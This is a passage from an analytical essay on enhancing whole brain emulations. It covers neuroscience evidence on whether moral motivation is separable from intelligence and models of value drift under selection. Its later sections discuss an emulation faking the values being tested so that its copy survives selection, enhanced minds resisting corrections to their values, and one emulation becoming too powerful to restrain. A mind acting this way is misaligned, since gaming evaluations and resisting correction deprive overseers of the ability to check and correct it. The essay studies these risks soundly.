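Chalmers calls a method of producing intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction doesn't qualify, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Emulation doesn't clearly qualify either, because once a copy is faithful, a more detailed scan only makes it more like the donor. Chalmers concludes that emulation can lead to greater-than-human intelligence only with the help of some other method. The methods above differ in how much of that help they could provide.

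| Method | What operators could keep adding | What would probably limit the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training and selection | Copies and lessons | What an unaltered brain can learn |
| Drugs and stimulation | Higher doses | Side effects |
| Altered plasticity | Larger changes to the rules | Lost memories and seizures |
| Extra tissue | Neurons and long-distance fibres | Connecting them usefully |
| Attached software | Better programs | The link to the brain |
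| Linked brains | More brains | Coordination between them |
| Random search | More rounds | Slow tests and a shortage of helpful changes |

Attached software is the clearest case of an extendible method. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better algorithms accounted for a factor of about 43,000. Random search is also extendible in principle, because operators can improve both the search and the tests. Adding tissue might be extendible too, if someone learns how to connect it. The first three methods look more like one-off gains.

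Even an extendible method may not keep raising intelligence indefinitely. Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion relies on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every round makes the mind 10% more intelligent, ten rounds multiply its intelligence by 2.6. But if the first round adds 10%, the second 5%, the third 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Nobody knows which pattern an emulated brain would follow. Chalmers suspects that enhancing biological brains would be at most a first stage, because they are slow and perhaps because of their architecture. An emulation could run faster than a biological brain, but it would have the same architecture.

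### The bird and the airliner

Yudkowsky (2008) gave the best-known argument that upgrading a human brain is harder than building an AI, comparing it to upgrading a living bird into a Boeing 747 without killing it. He argued that anyone who understood the brain well enough to upgrade it would already understand enough to build an AI. He also argued that the brain's parts work only within narrow limits, so that a shift in neurotransmitter balance can cause serious mental illness, and that the risk of insanity grows as a mind moves further from the normal human design. He thought it more likely that people would build an AI first and have it upgrade human minds.

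The usual reply is that an emulated brain is much easier to experiment on than a living one. Sotala and Yampolskiy, drawing on Shulman, point out that emulations could try a change on copies and restore them if it failed. The neuroscientist Randal Koene (2011) emphasises that access to every operation of the mind would allow gradual, tentative changes. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, concedes that the brain looks like "spaghetti code" but argues that people can try variations, as evolution did, and copy whatever works.

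This is a good answer to the worry about killing the bird, because surgeons get one attempt per patient, while operators of an emulation would get as many as they could pay for. It is less convincing on the worry about design, since being able to undo a failure doesn't make the next attempt more likely to succeed, and at present prices each attempt at a serious test would cost millions of dollars. The reply also works best for small changes whose effects show up quickly. Making an emulation far smarter than its donor would probably take many changes that work together, and some of the harm might appear only after years.

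Yudkowsky has since become more supportive of making humans smarter. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen reports that Yudkowsky now suggests it as a main way to avoid disaster from AI, provided people first delay the most dangerous systems. This position is compatible with the bird argument, which was mostly about which technology would come first, and it is not an endorsement of emulation. Benson-Tilsen favours genetic changes made before birth because they start from a brain that already works, whereas an emulation project would have to build a working brain before it could improve one.

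## What brain damage, drugs and psychopathy show about the basis of morality

The hope and the danger of emulation both depend on whether a mind can stop caring about other people without becoming less intelligent. If it can't, a copy good enough to do useful work would probably keep its donor's conscience. If it can, a modelling error or a deliberate change might remove the conscience and leave the abilities intact. Nobody can test this on an emulation, but the effects of brain injuries, drugs and psychopathy provide rough evidence.

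Someone can know that stealing is wrong without feeling guilty at the thought of it, or feel guilty and steal anyway. Researchers therefore need to measure separately whether people know a rule, feel moved to follow it, and act on it. Moral motivation is mostly a matter of feeling, which is the hardest of the three to measure, and many studies test only what people say about imaginary cases.

### Prefrontal damage in adults

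The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) lies low in the frontal lobes, near the midline. It sends signals to regions that produce the bodily responses of emotion, such as sweating. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, 2007) studied six people who had damage to this area on both sides of the brain, acquired as adults, four from burst blood vessels and two from tumour surgery. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143. Using interviews and family reports, a neuropsychologist rated empathy, embarrassment and guilt as severely impaired in five of them and mildly to moderately impaired in the sixth.

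The patients answered yes or no to 50 written scenarios, as did 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain. Some scenarios involved harming someone directly, such as pushing a person off a bridge to stop a runaway boxcar from hitting five others. On the 13 hardest of these, the patients' odds of approving the harm were about five times those of either comparison group. On eight easier ones, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, every patient and nearly everyone else rejected the harm. The groups also gave similar answers when the harm was less direct.

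Koenigs and colleagues concluded that the patients still knew the rules and relied on them when the rules gave a clear answer. When two rules conflicted, horror at the act held most people back, but the patients lacked that feeling.

Kahane and Shackel (2008), in *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?*, objected that many of the scenarios did not set the greater good against a duty. They asked five moral philosophers to classify the scenarios, and only eight of the 13 hard ones qualified as posing that conflict. When Koenigs and colleagues reanalysed their data using the philosophers' categories, the patients chose the greater good 71% of the time, compared with 51% and 49% in the two comparison groups. In nine scenarios that set self-interest against duty, the patients approved of the selfish act only 6% of the time, compared with 2% and 10% in the comparison groups.

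The patients' answers to the dilemmas don't show that they had become immoral, since many philosophers would defend sacrificing one person to save five. The families' reports are better evidence that the patients had lost concern for others. The IQ scores date from after the damage, so they can't rule out some loss of intelligence.

The main result has held up well. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists similar findings from several teams in patients with vmPFC damage, frontal head injuries and frontotemporal dementia. A review, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, adds that patients with vmPFC damage judge acts mainly by their outcomes and give too little weight to intentions.

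However, patients with vmPFC damage are not always more calculating than other people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but *The role of social cognition in decision making* describes these patients rejecting unfair offers more often than other people do. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled anger. The game also involves real money, whereas the bridge dilemma is hypothetical, and nobody knows what the patients would do on a real bridge.

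### Prefrontal damage in infancy

Prefrontal damage impairs morality more when it happens before a child has learned social and moral rules. Anderson, Bechara and colleagues (1999), in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, examined two adults who had suffered such damage before they were 16 months old. Both had normal basic cognitive abilities. But unlike patients injured as adults, they reasoned poorly about social and moral questions, which suggests they had never properly learned the rules.

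One of the two patients had a tumour removed from the right frontal lobe at three months. Anderson and colleagues report that he recovered very well and developed normally at first, with only mild trouble controlling his behaviour in early grade school. By nine he lacked motivation and had little social contact. According to Greene and Haidt (2002), both patients lied, stole, neglected their children and were sometimes violent, all without apparent remorse. Patients injured as adults, by contrast, are more likely to hurt themselves than to hurt others.

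Two patients are too few to establish a rule, but later research from the University of Iowa found a similar pattern. *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* reports that people with early damage to this region (the vmPFC) significantly more often judged it acceptable to break moral rules or harm others for their own benefit. One thought it would be fine to lie on a résumé or to harm an annoying boss. Patients injured as adults rejected nearly all the selfish acts in Koenigs and colleagues' scenarios, so the vmPFC seems to matter more for learning moral rules than for remembering them.

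A copy of an adult would start with the moral rules the donor had learned. If the copy lost moral feeling, it could still answer most questions about right and wrong well, so an interview might miss the loss.

### Crime after brain injury

Frontotemporal dementia gradually destroys the frontal and temporal lobes, and often changes people's conduct before it affects their memory. *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior* (Darby, Horn and colleagues, 2017) cites studies in which 37 to 57% of patients with the behavioural form had committed a crime, although the figures include shoplifting and traffic violations. This shows that decent people's conduct can change late in life. It is weaker evidence that people can lose their morality without other mental changes, because the disease also causes apathy and impulsiveness, and eventually damages most mental abilities.

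Injuries confined to one place give a cleaner comparison. Darby and colleagues searched the medical literature and found 17 patients whose crimes were clearly linked in time to a brain lesion (an area of damage). Fifteen had no criminal record before the lesion, and the other two stopped offending after treatment. Twelve had committed violent crimes. Nine of the lesions were in the medial or orbital frontal cortex, and others were in the temporal lobes or deeper in the brain. No single region was damaged in every case.

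To look for something the lesions had in common, Darby and colleagues used brain scans of 1,000 healthy people. For each lesion, they found the regions whose activity normally rises and falls with activity at that spot. All 17 spots were connected in this way to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and to the front of the temporal lobes. The shared network overlapped with regions that are active when people make moral decisions, weigh up rewards or work out what others are thinking, but not with regions involved in empathy or self-control. Another 23 cases, in which the timing was less certain, gave nearly the same map.

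This method, lesion network mapping, is now in dispute. van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, show that most of it reduces to one formula:

map = Σ (m_s × C)

*C* is a table of how strongly each brain region is connected to every other region in healthy people. For each patient *s*, m_s picks out the rows that match the damaged regions, and the method adds up those rows. If the lesions are scattered around the brain, the result starts to resemble the sum of all the table's rows, which is the same whatever illness the patients have. In simulations, 20 to 25 scattered lesions were enough for a correlation above 0.62 with that sum. Of the 78 maps tested that had lesion data, 70 did not differ significantly from what random lesions would produce.

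Defenders answer that good studies check whether a map is specific to one condition, as Darby and colleagues did by comparing their cases with 63 lesions that caused other syndromes. In Askham (2026), *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, Shan Siddiqi of Harvard says that he and Michael Fox, who worked on the crime study, reanalysed their own data and found condition-specific results. Martijn van den Heuvel replies that extra tests can't fix a method that draws every map from a single table. František Váša of King's College London takes a position between the two. The crime network remains a hypothesis until this dispute is settled. The dispute doesn't affect the case histories, which show that new criminal behaviour can follow damage to several parts of the brain.

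But the histories don't show that these patients had lost moral feeling. Nobody tested their moral judgement for the study, and a person may commit assault because of poor self-control or confusion. Published cases are also a biased sample. One expert told the Science Media Centre that doctors tend to write up a case only when they find a link between a lesion and a crime.

### The uncinate fasciculus

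Another approach is to look for damage to white matter, the bundles of axons that connect distant parts of the brain. One bundle, the uncinate fasciculus, connects the orbitofrontal cortex with the front of the temporal lobe and the amygdala, which helps to process emotion. *Brain injuries linked to criminal behavior highlight importance of white matter tract* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Kletenik and colleagues that compared 17 people who turned to crime after a brain lesion with 706 people whose lesions had caused other symptoms. The lesion touched the right uncinate fasciculus in 71% of the first group and 14% of the second.

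The basic comparison depends only on whether the lesion overlaps the cable, so it avoids the disputed formula. But it probably isn't an independent replication, because Darby and Fox were among the authors and the 17 cases are probably mostly the same.

The percentages are also easy to misread. They correspond to about 12 people who turned to crime and 99 who didn't, all with damage to the same cable. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1% of all patients with brain lesions turn to crime. The share among those with damage to the right uncinate would then be

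0.71 × 0.01 ÷ (0.71 × 0.01 + 0.14 × 0.99) ≈ 5%.

The same calculation gives about 0.3% for patients without the damage. The damage would therefore make crime about 14 times as likely, but 95% of patients with it would still not turn to crime. *Certain Brain Injuries May Be Linked to Violent Crime* (Filley, 2026), by one of the study's authors, also stresses that many people with this damage never commit violent crimes and that most criminals don't have it.

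A larger collection of cases does not clearly support a special role for the right side. Miller, Lu and colleagues gathered 61 lesions that preceded new aggression in *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (2026). Of these, 31% were on the right, 28% on the left and 41% on both sides, and no region was damaged in a majority of cases. The lesions fell into two groups, which the researchers connect with motivation and with loss of inhibition. The same objection applies to this grouping, because it relies on lesion network mapping, but not to the counts of lesion locations. Aggression is also broader than crime, and 29 of the patients had appeared in the earlier research on criminal behaviour.

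### Serotonin and harm

Drugs can shift moral judgement without destroying tissue. Crockett and colleagues (2010) gave healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, a common antidepressant that increases serotonin activity. According to *Normal Human Variation*, people on the drug were less likely to approve of directly harming one person to save a greater number. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Damage to the vmPFC has the opposite effect on both.

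In a follow-up with real consequences, *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) had people choose how much money they would accept in return for electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger. Most people are more reluctant to profit from a stranger's pain than from their own. Citalopram made them more reluctant in both cases, while levodopa, which raises dopamine, reduced the extra concern for the stranger.

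Serotonin may make people more cautious rather than kinder. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* describes a hypothesis that serotonin helps people hold back when they expect something bad to happen, whether or not anyone else is involved. Lowering serotonin removes this hesitation. The experiments were also short and used willing volunteers, so they provide little evidence about how a permanent change would affect someone's character, or whether the volunteers' moral beliefs changed at all.

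### Psychopathy and intelligence

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that affects roughly 1% of people. *White Matter Correlates of Psychopathic Traits in a Japanese Community Sample* explains that the standard checklist covers two broad groups of traits. The first consists of callousness, deceit and lack of empathy, and the second of impulsive and antisocial behaviour. People with the callous traits are the closest thing in ordinary life to a mind with intact intelligence but no moral motivation.

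The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who wrote the first formal criteria for psychopathy, thought psychopaths were usually cleverer than average. Later research doesn't support this, and *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* describes the relationship as generally weak. A 2019 meta-analysis by Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found a correlation of −0.07 between psychopathy and intelligence, so someone one standard deviation above average in psychopathy would be expected to score about one IQ point below average.

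An overall psychopathy score can hide differences between callous and antisocial traits. *Psychopathy and Decision-Making* gave 60 offenders a reasoning test and a dice gambling game. Neither group of traits was significantly related to reasoning. Offenders with more antisocial traits made riskier bets (a correlation of −0.35 with good play), but those with more callous traits did not. Sixty people are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but the result fits a wider pattern. *Dangerously Intelligent* (Silverio, Lyons and Burton, 2023) associates callous traits with success in careers and education, and impulsive traits with crime.

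Many psychopaths also seem to know what is wrong. Early research by James Blair suggested that they could not tell moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. In 2012, Aharoni and colleagues gave 109 prisoners a version of this test that made it harder to give answers just to look good. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, but some individual psychopathic traits and IQ did, so the question isn't fully settled.

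Brain scans have not found a single cause of psychopathy. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* reports several studies in which the uncinate fasciculus appeared less intact in psychopaths, mostly linked to callous and manipulative traits. But *Evaluating and reformulating the developmental taxonomic theory of antisocial behaviour* describes a more intact tract in adolescents with conduct disorder, perhaps because it matures early in them. *The analysis of the prefrontal cortex and its facilitator role of violence* (2026) includes a study of 21 white-collar criminals whose left vmPFC was thicker than that of other offenders.

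### How separable morality and capability look

| Evidence | Knowing the rules | Feeling their force | Acting on them | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vmPFC damage in adults | Mostly intact | Greatly reduced | Harm themselves more than others | Normal range in most |
| Prefrontal damage in infancy | Poor | Little apparent remorse | Lying, stealing, some violence | Normal on basic tests |
| Crime after a lesion | Not tested | Not tested | Changed | Not compared |
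| Citalopram | Not tested | More averse to harm | Less willing to cause pain for money | Not the focus |
| Psychopathy | Often intact | Reduced | Varies widely | About average |

People who score normally on intelligence tests can have weak or missing moral feeling. But these tests are short and have clear instructions, while running a company or a long research project requires setting goals and sticking to them for months. Patients with vmPFC damage are often bad at this. *The Big Minority View* lists poor planning, weak abstract reasoning and inflexible thinking among the lasting effects of frontal lobe injuries. One of the six patients Koenigs and colleagues studied failed every category of a standard card-sorting test, although the other five did well.

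Greene and Haidt report that both patients injured in infancy did poorly on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players choose cards from several decks. Some decks pay large rewards but lose money overall, and healthy players gradually learn to avoid them. A patient who keeps choosing those decks is insensitive to their own future losses as well as to other people's suffering. This may be because the vmPFC helps attach emotional value to outcomes of every kind, in which case damage that removes guilt will often remove prudence too.

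Psychopathy is therefore better evidence than brain damage that intelligence and moral motivation are separable. Callous people can plan, and some do well in demanding careers. But they grew up among other people, learned the rules and still respond to punishment and reputation to varying degrees, so their behaviour is only a rough guide to how a mind with no moral motivation would behave.

The evidence also counts against a single moral centre that an accident could delete. Darby and colleagues cite a study in which only 14% of patients with injuries to the frontal lobes, the most suspect part of the brain, became violent. Damage elsewhere can even have the opposite effect. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with damage to both hippocampi, which are essential for forming memories,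 were less willing than healthy people to harm one person to save several. *Evil’s Anatomy* reports that early deprivation can also have lasting effects on the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and on later behaviour.

Moral feeling seems largely separable from the reasoning that IQ tests measure, but only partly separable from good long-term judgement. A mind could probably lose most of its concern for others and stay capable, but many crude ways of removing that concern would also make the mind worse at planning.

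### From lesions to precise edits

Lesions are very imprecise. The human brain sample described earlier had about 16,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre, so a lesion of one cubic centimetre destroys around 16 million, along with any axons passing through. Surviving regions lose their usual input and may reorganise over the following months. An edit to an emulation could change one type of receptor or one set of connections and leave everything around it unchanged.

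Lesion studies may therefore overstate the side effects of a careful edit. If guilt and prudence depend on different neurons that lie close together, a stroke would remove both, but an edit could remove only guilt. If they depend on the same neurons, even a perfect edit would affect both. Lesion studies can't distinguish these possibilities, because they rarely show what individual cells do.

Citalopram gives some reason to think that fairly simple changes could work, since altering a single chemical system shifts how people weigh harm. But the drug acts throughout the brain and its effects are modest, so it doesn't show that anyone could remove moral motivation altogether. It shifts judgement toward avoiding harm, so an edit might strengthen concern for others as well as weaken it. Damage to both hippocampi shifts judgement in the same direction but also harms memory, a side effect that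 a precise edit might avoid.

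## Would human values survive enhancement, and would that be enough?

Making an emulation smarter may unintentionally change its values. A change that raises its intelligence may also alter its feelings toward other people. A smarter mind may reconsider its old values and drop some of them. The emulation might also have great power, little company and centuries of experience, which may change it even if nobody modifies the brain model again.

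These causes of change need different remedies. Better engineering could reduce side effects, for example, but it wouldn't stop a mind from abandoning its old values after reasoning about them.

### How side effects add up

A small model, in which all the numbers are assumed, illustrates how side effects could accumulate. It tracks one value, concern for strangers, measured in standard deviations of its variation among people. Operators improve the emulation in rounds, as in the evolutionary search described earlier, and keep one altered copy each round. Suppose each change they keep also shifts concern for strangers by a random amount, typically 0.1 standard deviations, and is equally likely to raise or lower it.

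Random shifts partly cancel out, so the typical total grows with the square root of the number of rounds:

0.1 × √25 = 0.5

After 25 rounds, the emulation would have about a two-in-three chance of being within half a standard deviation of where it started, which is less than ordinary people differ from each other.

The outlook is worse if the changes that raise intelligence also tend to lower concern for strangers. Suppose operators make 100 variants in each round and keep the most intelligent. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, puts the average gap between the highest and lowest of 100 draws from a bell curve at 5.015 standard deviations, so the highest is about 2.51 above the mean. If a variant's effects on intelligence and on concern have a correlation of −0.1, the average shift in each round is

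2.51 × (−0.1) × 0.1 ≈ −0.025

This shift has the same direction every time, so it grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

| Rounds | Typical random shift | Average shift from selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.025 |
| 16 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 25 | 0.5 | −0.63 |
| 100 | 1.0 | −2.5 |

After 100 rounds, an emulation that began with average concern for strangers would typically care less about them than 99% of people do. One that began two standard deviations above average would typically fall to the average after about 80 rounds.

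### The breeders' formula

The shift from selection is an example of what breeders call a correlated response. Walsh (2023), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, gives the formula as

CR_y = i_x h_x h_y r_A σ_P(y)

CR_y is the change in trait *y* in the next generation when breeders select only for trait *x*. The selection intensity, i_x, is how many standard deviations above average the chosen parents are in *x*. The terms h_x and h_y are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities, and heritability here means the share of the variation in a trait that parents reliably pass on. The genetic correlation, r_A, measures how closely the inherited parts of the two traits vary together, and σ_P(y) is the standard deviation of *y*.

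The formula follows in two steps. Selecting for *x* raises its inherited part by i_x h_x σ_A(x), where σ_A(x) is the standard deviation of that inherited part. For each unit of that rise, the inherited part of *y* changes by r_A σ_A(y) / σ_A(x). Multiplying the two cancels σ_A(x) and leaves i_x h_x r_A σ_A(y), where σ_A(y) = h_y σ_P(y).

Copying an emulation passes on every change to its brain, so heritability is less of a limit than it is in animals. But the intelligence test may be inaccurate, which has the same effect as a low h_x. If test scores correlate at 0.7 with true ability, the average shift in concern after 25 rounds is 0.44 instead of 0.63. The gain in intelligence shrinks by the same proportion, so operators would need 43% more rounds to reach the original gain, which would bring the shift back to 0.63 and make the random drift about 20% larger.

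Predicting one trait at a time can also produce large errors. In an example from Walsh, breeders choose crop plants with less oil, more protein and a higher yield than average. Treating protein separately predicts that it will rise by 2.7 units in the next generation, but taking the correlations between the traits into account predicts a rise of 12.3. Operators who estimated the side effects on honesty, patience and compassion separately could make the same kind of mistake.

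Nobody knows whether changes that make a brain more intelligent would tend to increase or decrease its concern for others, or by how much. Psychopathy and intelligence have a very weak negative correlation among people, which hints that selecting for intelligence might slightly favour concern for others. But people's brains are the products of long evolution, so differences between them are a poor guide to the effects of random changes to one brain.

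The model also covers only one value. If a mind had 50 independent values and each drifted at random for 25 rounds, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one had moved by more than a standard deviation. Testers might not know which values to check. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite research suggesting that people are often unaware of their own values.

### What happened to dairy cattle

Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966), in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*, wrote that selecting for one characteristic almost always changes others. For example, American Holstein cattle became less fertile during 40 years of selection for milk production that began in 1964. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* identifies 234 regions of the genome that show signs of selection, and 125 of them contain or lie near genes known to affect fertility.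 This doesn't prove that those genes caused the decline, but it shows how selection for milk production could have affected fertility through many regions of the genome at once.

According to *Identification of loci associated with conception rate in primiparous Holstein cows*, the decline in fertility continued until 2003, when breeders began to include fertility in the score they used to choose animals. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Genes that increase milk production may reduce fertility, or fertility may have declined because nobody was selecting for it. In the cows this study examined, the correlations between milk and fertility were small and could have been zero.

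Neglect could harm an emulation's values too. Random changes may damage compassion more often than they improve it, just as they do with intelligence. If the average change lowered concern for strangers by 0.025 standard deviations, the result would be as bad as in the model above, even if concern and intelligence were uncorrelated.

The breeders responded by selecting for both traits, and operators could do the same by scoring each copy on its values as well as its intelligence. But a cow can't fake its fertility, whereas an emulation might work out that the test decides which copies continue and fake the values being tested. Selection would then favour copies that are good at passing the test, whether or not they care about anyone.

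### Changing values by thinking

People also revise their values by thinking about them. Someone might learn more about how animals live and decide to stop eating meat. Most people who care about morality want to correct their moral mistakes, and an emulation that kept exactly the values the person had when scanned would lose the ability to do so.

Some supporters of emulation therefore welcome changes that come from reflection. They argue that people really want the future to follow the values they would have if they were wiser and had longer to think, rather than their present values. Making people smarter would show what those values are, so nobody would have to guess. A large and varied group could correct any member whose thinking went badly wrong.

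This argument assumes that enhancement leaves the person's judgement intact. Suppose a side effect of enhancement dulls an emulation's sympathy. The emulation may then reflect on its old values and sincerely conclude that sympathy was a mistake. Each step of its reasoning could be valid, but it would start from different feelings. Outside observers might be unable to tell this change from moral progress.

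One way to test a change in values after enhancement would be to give the smarter mind's arguments for it to a saved copy of the original mind, with plenty of time to think. If the copy agrees, the change is easier to defend as one the original would have endorsed. The test works well when the two minds are close in ability, but a much smarter mind might be able to persuade the copy of something false.

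Many small changes could also add up to a large change in values. *Technology will destroy human nature* describes a person who can edit their own desires. Permanent bliss seems unappealing at first, but after a bad day they choose to feel slightly better. Permanent bliss then seems less objectionable, so they go a little further. They approve of every step, though they would have rejected the result at the start. A rule against changing any value by more than 0.2 standard deviations at a time would allow 25 steps of 0.1 in the same direction, or 2.5 in total. Comparing each new version with the original would reveal the change much sooner.

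Whether reflection can go wrong also depends on a disputed question in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. People's feelings about right and wrong are often vague and inconsistent. Some philosophers think there are facts about the right way to turn these feelings into a consistent set of values. If so, an emulation could get the answer wrong, or lack the ability or desire to look for it. Others think a person's real values are the ones they would reach by reflecting. In that case, the result might depend on where and with whom they reflected, and two copies of one donor could both reason carefully and still disagree. If they did, there would be no single answer to whether the donor's values had survived.

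### Long lives, isolation and power

A faithful copy of a kind person should still be kind a minute after it starts running, but it is harder to be confident that it will be kind after almost two years. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* describes strong evidence that people's personalities continue to develop throughout life, although people tend to expect their own to stay much the same. *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* notes that the changes people perceive in themselves can differ substantially from the real ones.

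This research covers ordinary human lifetimes. At five times real time, an emulation would experience a century in 20 years, and at a thousand times, in 37 days. If, hypothetically, a trait drifted at random by half a standard deviation every 20 years, it would typically move 3.5 standard deviations over a thousand years. Real traits may drift much less if something keeps pulling them back toward a normal level. Part of that pull may come from the brain, which an accurate model could reproduce, and part from family, friends and the law, which an emulation might not have.

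Speed would make isolation worse. To an emulation running a thousand times faster than real time, a ten-second pause in conversation with an ordinary person would last almost three hours. It could slow down to talk, but then it would lose much of the benefit of being fast.

Running emulations in a group would give each of them company. Thirty emulations would need 600,000 H100 chips by the earlier estimate, or about 1.5% of the world's AI chips. Humans lived in small bands for most of their history, so a group of that size might keep its members sane. But the members could all change in the same direction without noticing, because they would seem normal to each other.

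The effects of power are harder to judge. Very few autocrats have served their citizens well, and critics of emulation take this as a warning about giving any person superhuman abilities. But most autocrats wanted power and many were ruthless in getting it, so their record reflects the kind of people who gain power as well as its effects on them. A donor chosen for other reasons might do better.

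Power can also change how someone acts without changing their values. Some people keep their promises partly because others would punish them if they didn't. An emulation of such a person might stop keeping promises if it became far more capable than everyone else, even though its values were the same as before. Preventing value drift would not help with this, so somebody would have to limit the emulation's power or make sure that other minds were about as capable.

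### The case that values would survive

The optimistic argument is that an emulation starts with human values, so it has a reason to protect them. It can refuse changes that threaten those values and undo changes that have damaged them. As it gets smarter, it may learn how to improve itself without further drift while its values are still mostly intact.

The last step depends on reaching a threshold of ability in time. At 1.8 IQ points per round, as in the earlier hypothetical search, a gain of 30 points would take 17 rounds. With the same side effects as in the model above, concern for strangers would typically drift randomly by about 0.4 standard deviations and fall by about 0.4 because of selection. Many people would accept that risk. But if the threshold were 150 points away, the random drift would be about 0.9 standard deviations and the fall from selection about 1.9.

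Nobody knows how far away the threshold is, though the long waits between rounds mentioned earlier might help. Some critics doubt that anyone can make an emulation smarter step by step without affecting what it wants, unless they already understand values well enough to build a safe AI from scratch. If the critics are right, emulation would not avoid the problem of specifying values, though fast and capable emulated researchers might still help solve it. A smarter mind could also make bigger changes to itself, so protecting its values might get harder as its abilities improved.

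Emulations might not be able to refuse changes either. In an evolutionary search, the operators decide which copies to alter and keep. Donors who run the search on themselves may be unusually willing to take risks, because they would have accepted a scan that killed them and would then have to accept making many damaged copies of themselves.

Even if an emulation reaches the threshold, it will protect the values it has by then. If its concern for strangers has fallen by 0.4 standard deviations, for example, it might prevent any further change but also refuse to restore the original level, because it would now see that as a change for the worse. It would be more likely to agree to the restoration if it still cared about what its donor would have wanted.

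### Whether a changed mind would notice

An emulation can undo a change to its values only if it notices the change and objects to it. Experiments on ordinary people give some reason to doubt that it would notice.

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) describes a study in which 160 volunteers in a Swedish park rated how strongly they agreed with 12 moral statements. The researchers used a hidden slip of paper to reverse two of the statements while leaving the ratings unchanged, so someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers then asked the volunteers to explain some of their answers.

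People missed slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one. Many gave clear arguments for the opposite of their original view. People were more likely to notice a reversal when they had answered strongly, but still missed nearly a third of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. Those who described their moral opinions as strong did no better than the rest.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, found that when people mistakenly came to believe they had held a different political view, and argued for it, their attitudes could change lastingly.

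However, people may notice more than they report. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), 64 people chose between pairs of pictures, then were sometimes shown the picture they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Their pupils widened at the swaps whether or not they said anything, which suggests that they often noticed but were reluctant to speak up. The choices were about beauty, not morality, and some comparisons involved as few as 11 people, so the study doesn't settle what happened in the Swedish park. If people also notice changes to their moral answers without saying so, testers could look for signs of surprise in an emulation's neurons as well as listening to what it said.

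Value drift also differs from these experiments because it would change an enhanced emulation's values and leave the record of them accurate, whereas the volunteers' values stayed the same and the record changed. But an emulation that relied on memory might believe that it had always felt as it does now. *From Primary to Presidency* followed 602 Americans through the 2016 presidential election, and those who had changed their minds about a candidate remembered their earlier opinions as closer to their present ones than they really were.

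Saved copies of the original would be much more reliable. If repeated runs of one mind vary a fifth as much as different people do, as in an earlier example, detecting a shift of 0.025 standard deviations between one version and the next would take about 1,000 copies of each. Detecting a total shift of 0.63 standard deviations from the original would take only two or three of each. Testers would therefore detect shifts much more easily by comparing each new version with the original than with the version just before it, provided that their test measures the value.

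An emulation that notices a change in its values may not object to it. If it now thinks its donor was sentimental, a record of the donor's kindness will not persuade it to go back, so somebody else may have to decide whether to reverse the change.

### Whether human values are good enough

Critics of emulation argue that even if an enhanced emulation kept all its donor's values, this would not be enough, because having human values is different from caring about what other humans want. Societies need locks and police because people often put their own interests first. These critics say that an AI fully aligned with humanity would have no selfish desires and would want to survive only to keep helping people, a degree of selflessness that even good parents don't show toward their children.

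These critics add that human morality works best among people of roughly equal ability. Laws restrain an ordinary criminal because the police and courts are much more capable than any one person. If one emulation made itself far smarter than everyone else, nobody could restrain it. Even very capable emulations would be in danger, since a rival could improve itself faster and defeat them. The critics conclude that people need to solve AI alignment before they create enhanced emulations, because only a trustworthy and more capable AI could enforce the law on them.

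The opposing view defines alignment more narrowly. Its supporters don't think there is a single set of human values for an AI to follow, and ask only whether an AI could want what one particular person wants. A copy of that person seems the best candidate. Most copies would probably care at least a little about their original, and some would care almost as much about the original's interests as their own. Supporters expect that if such a copy became the most powerful mind in the world, it would protect its original. Some also suspect that only an emulation could be perfectly aligned with a person, because a person's values may be nearly as complicated as their whole mind.

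The two sides are mostly answering different questions. A copy could be completely loyal to its donor and still be a disaster for everyone else. The donor has good reason to trust a copy that shares their aims, but other people have to ask whether they would trust the donor with the same power.

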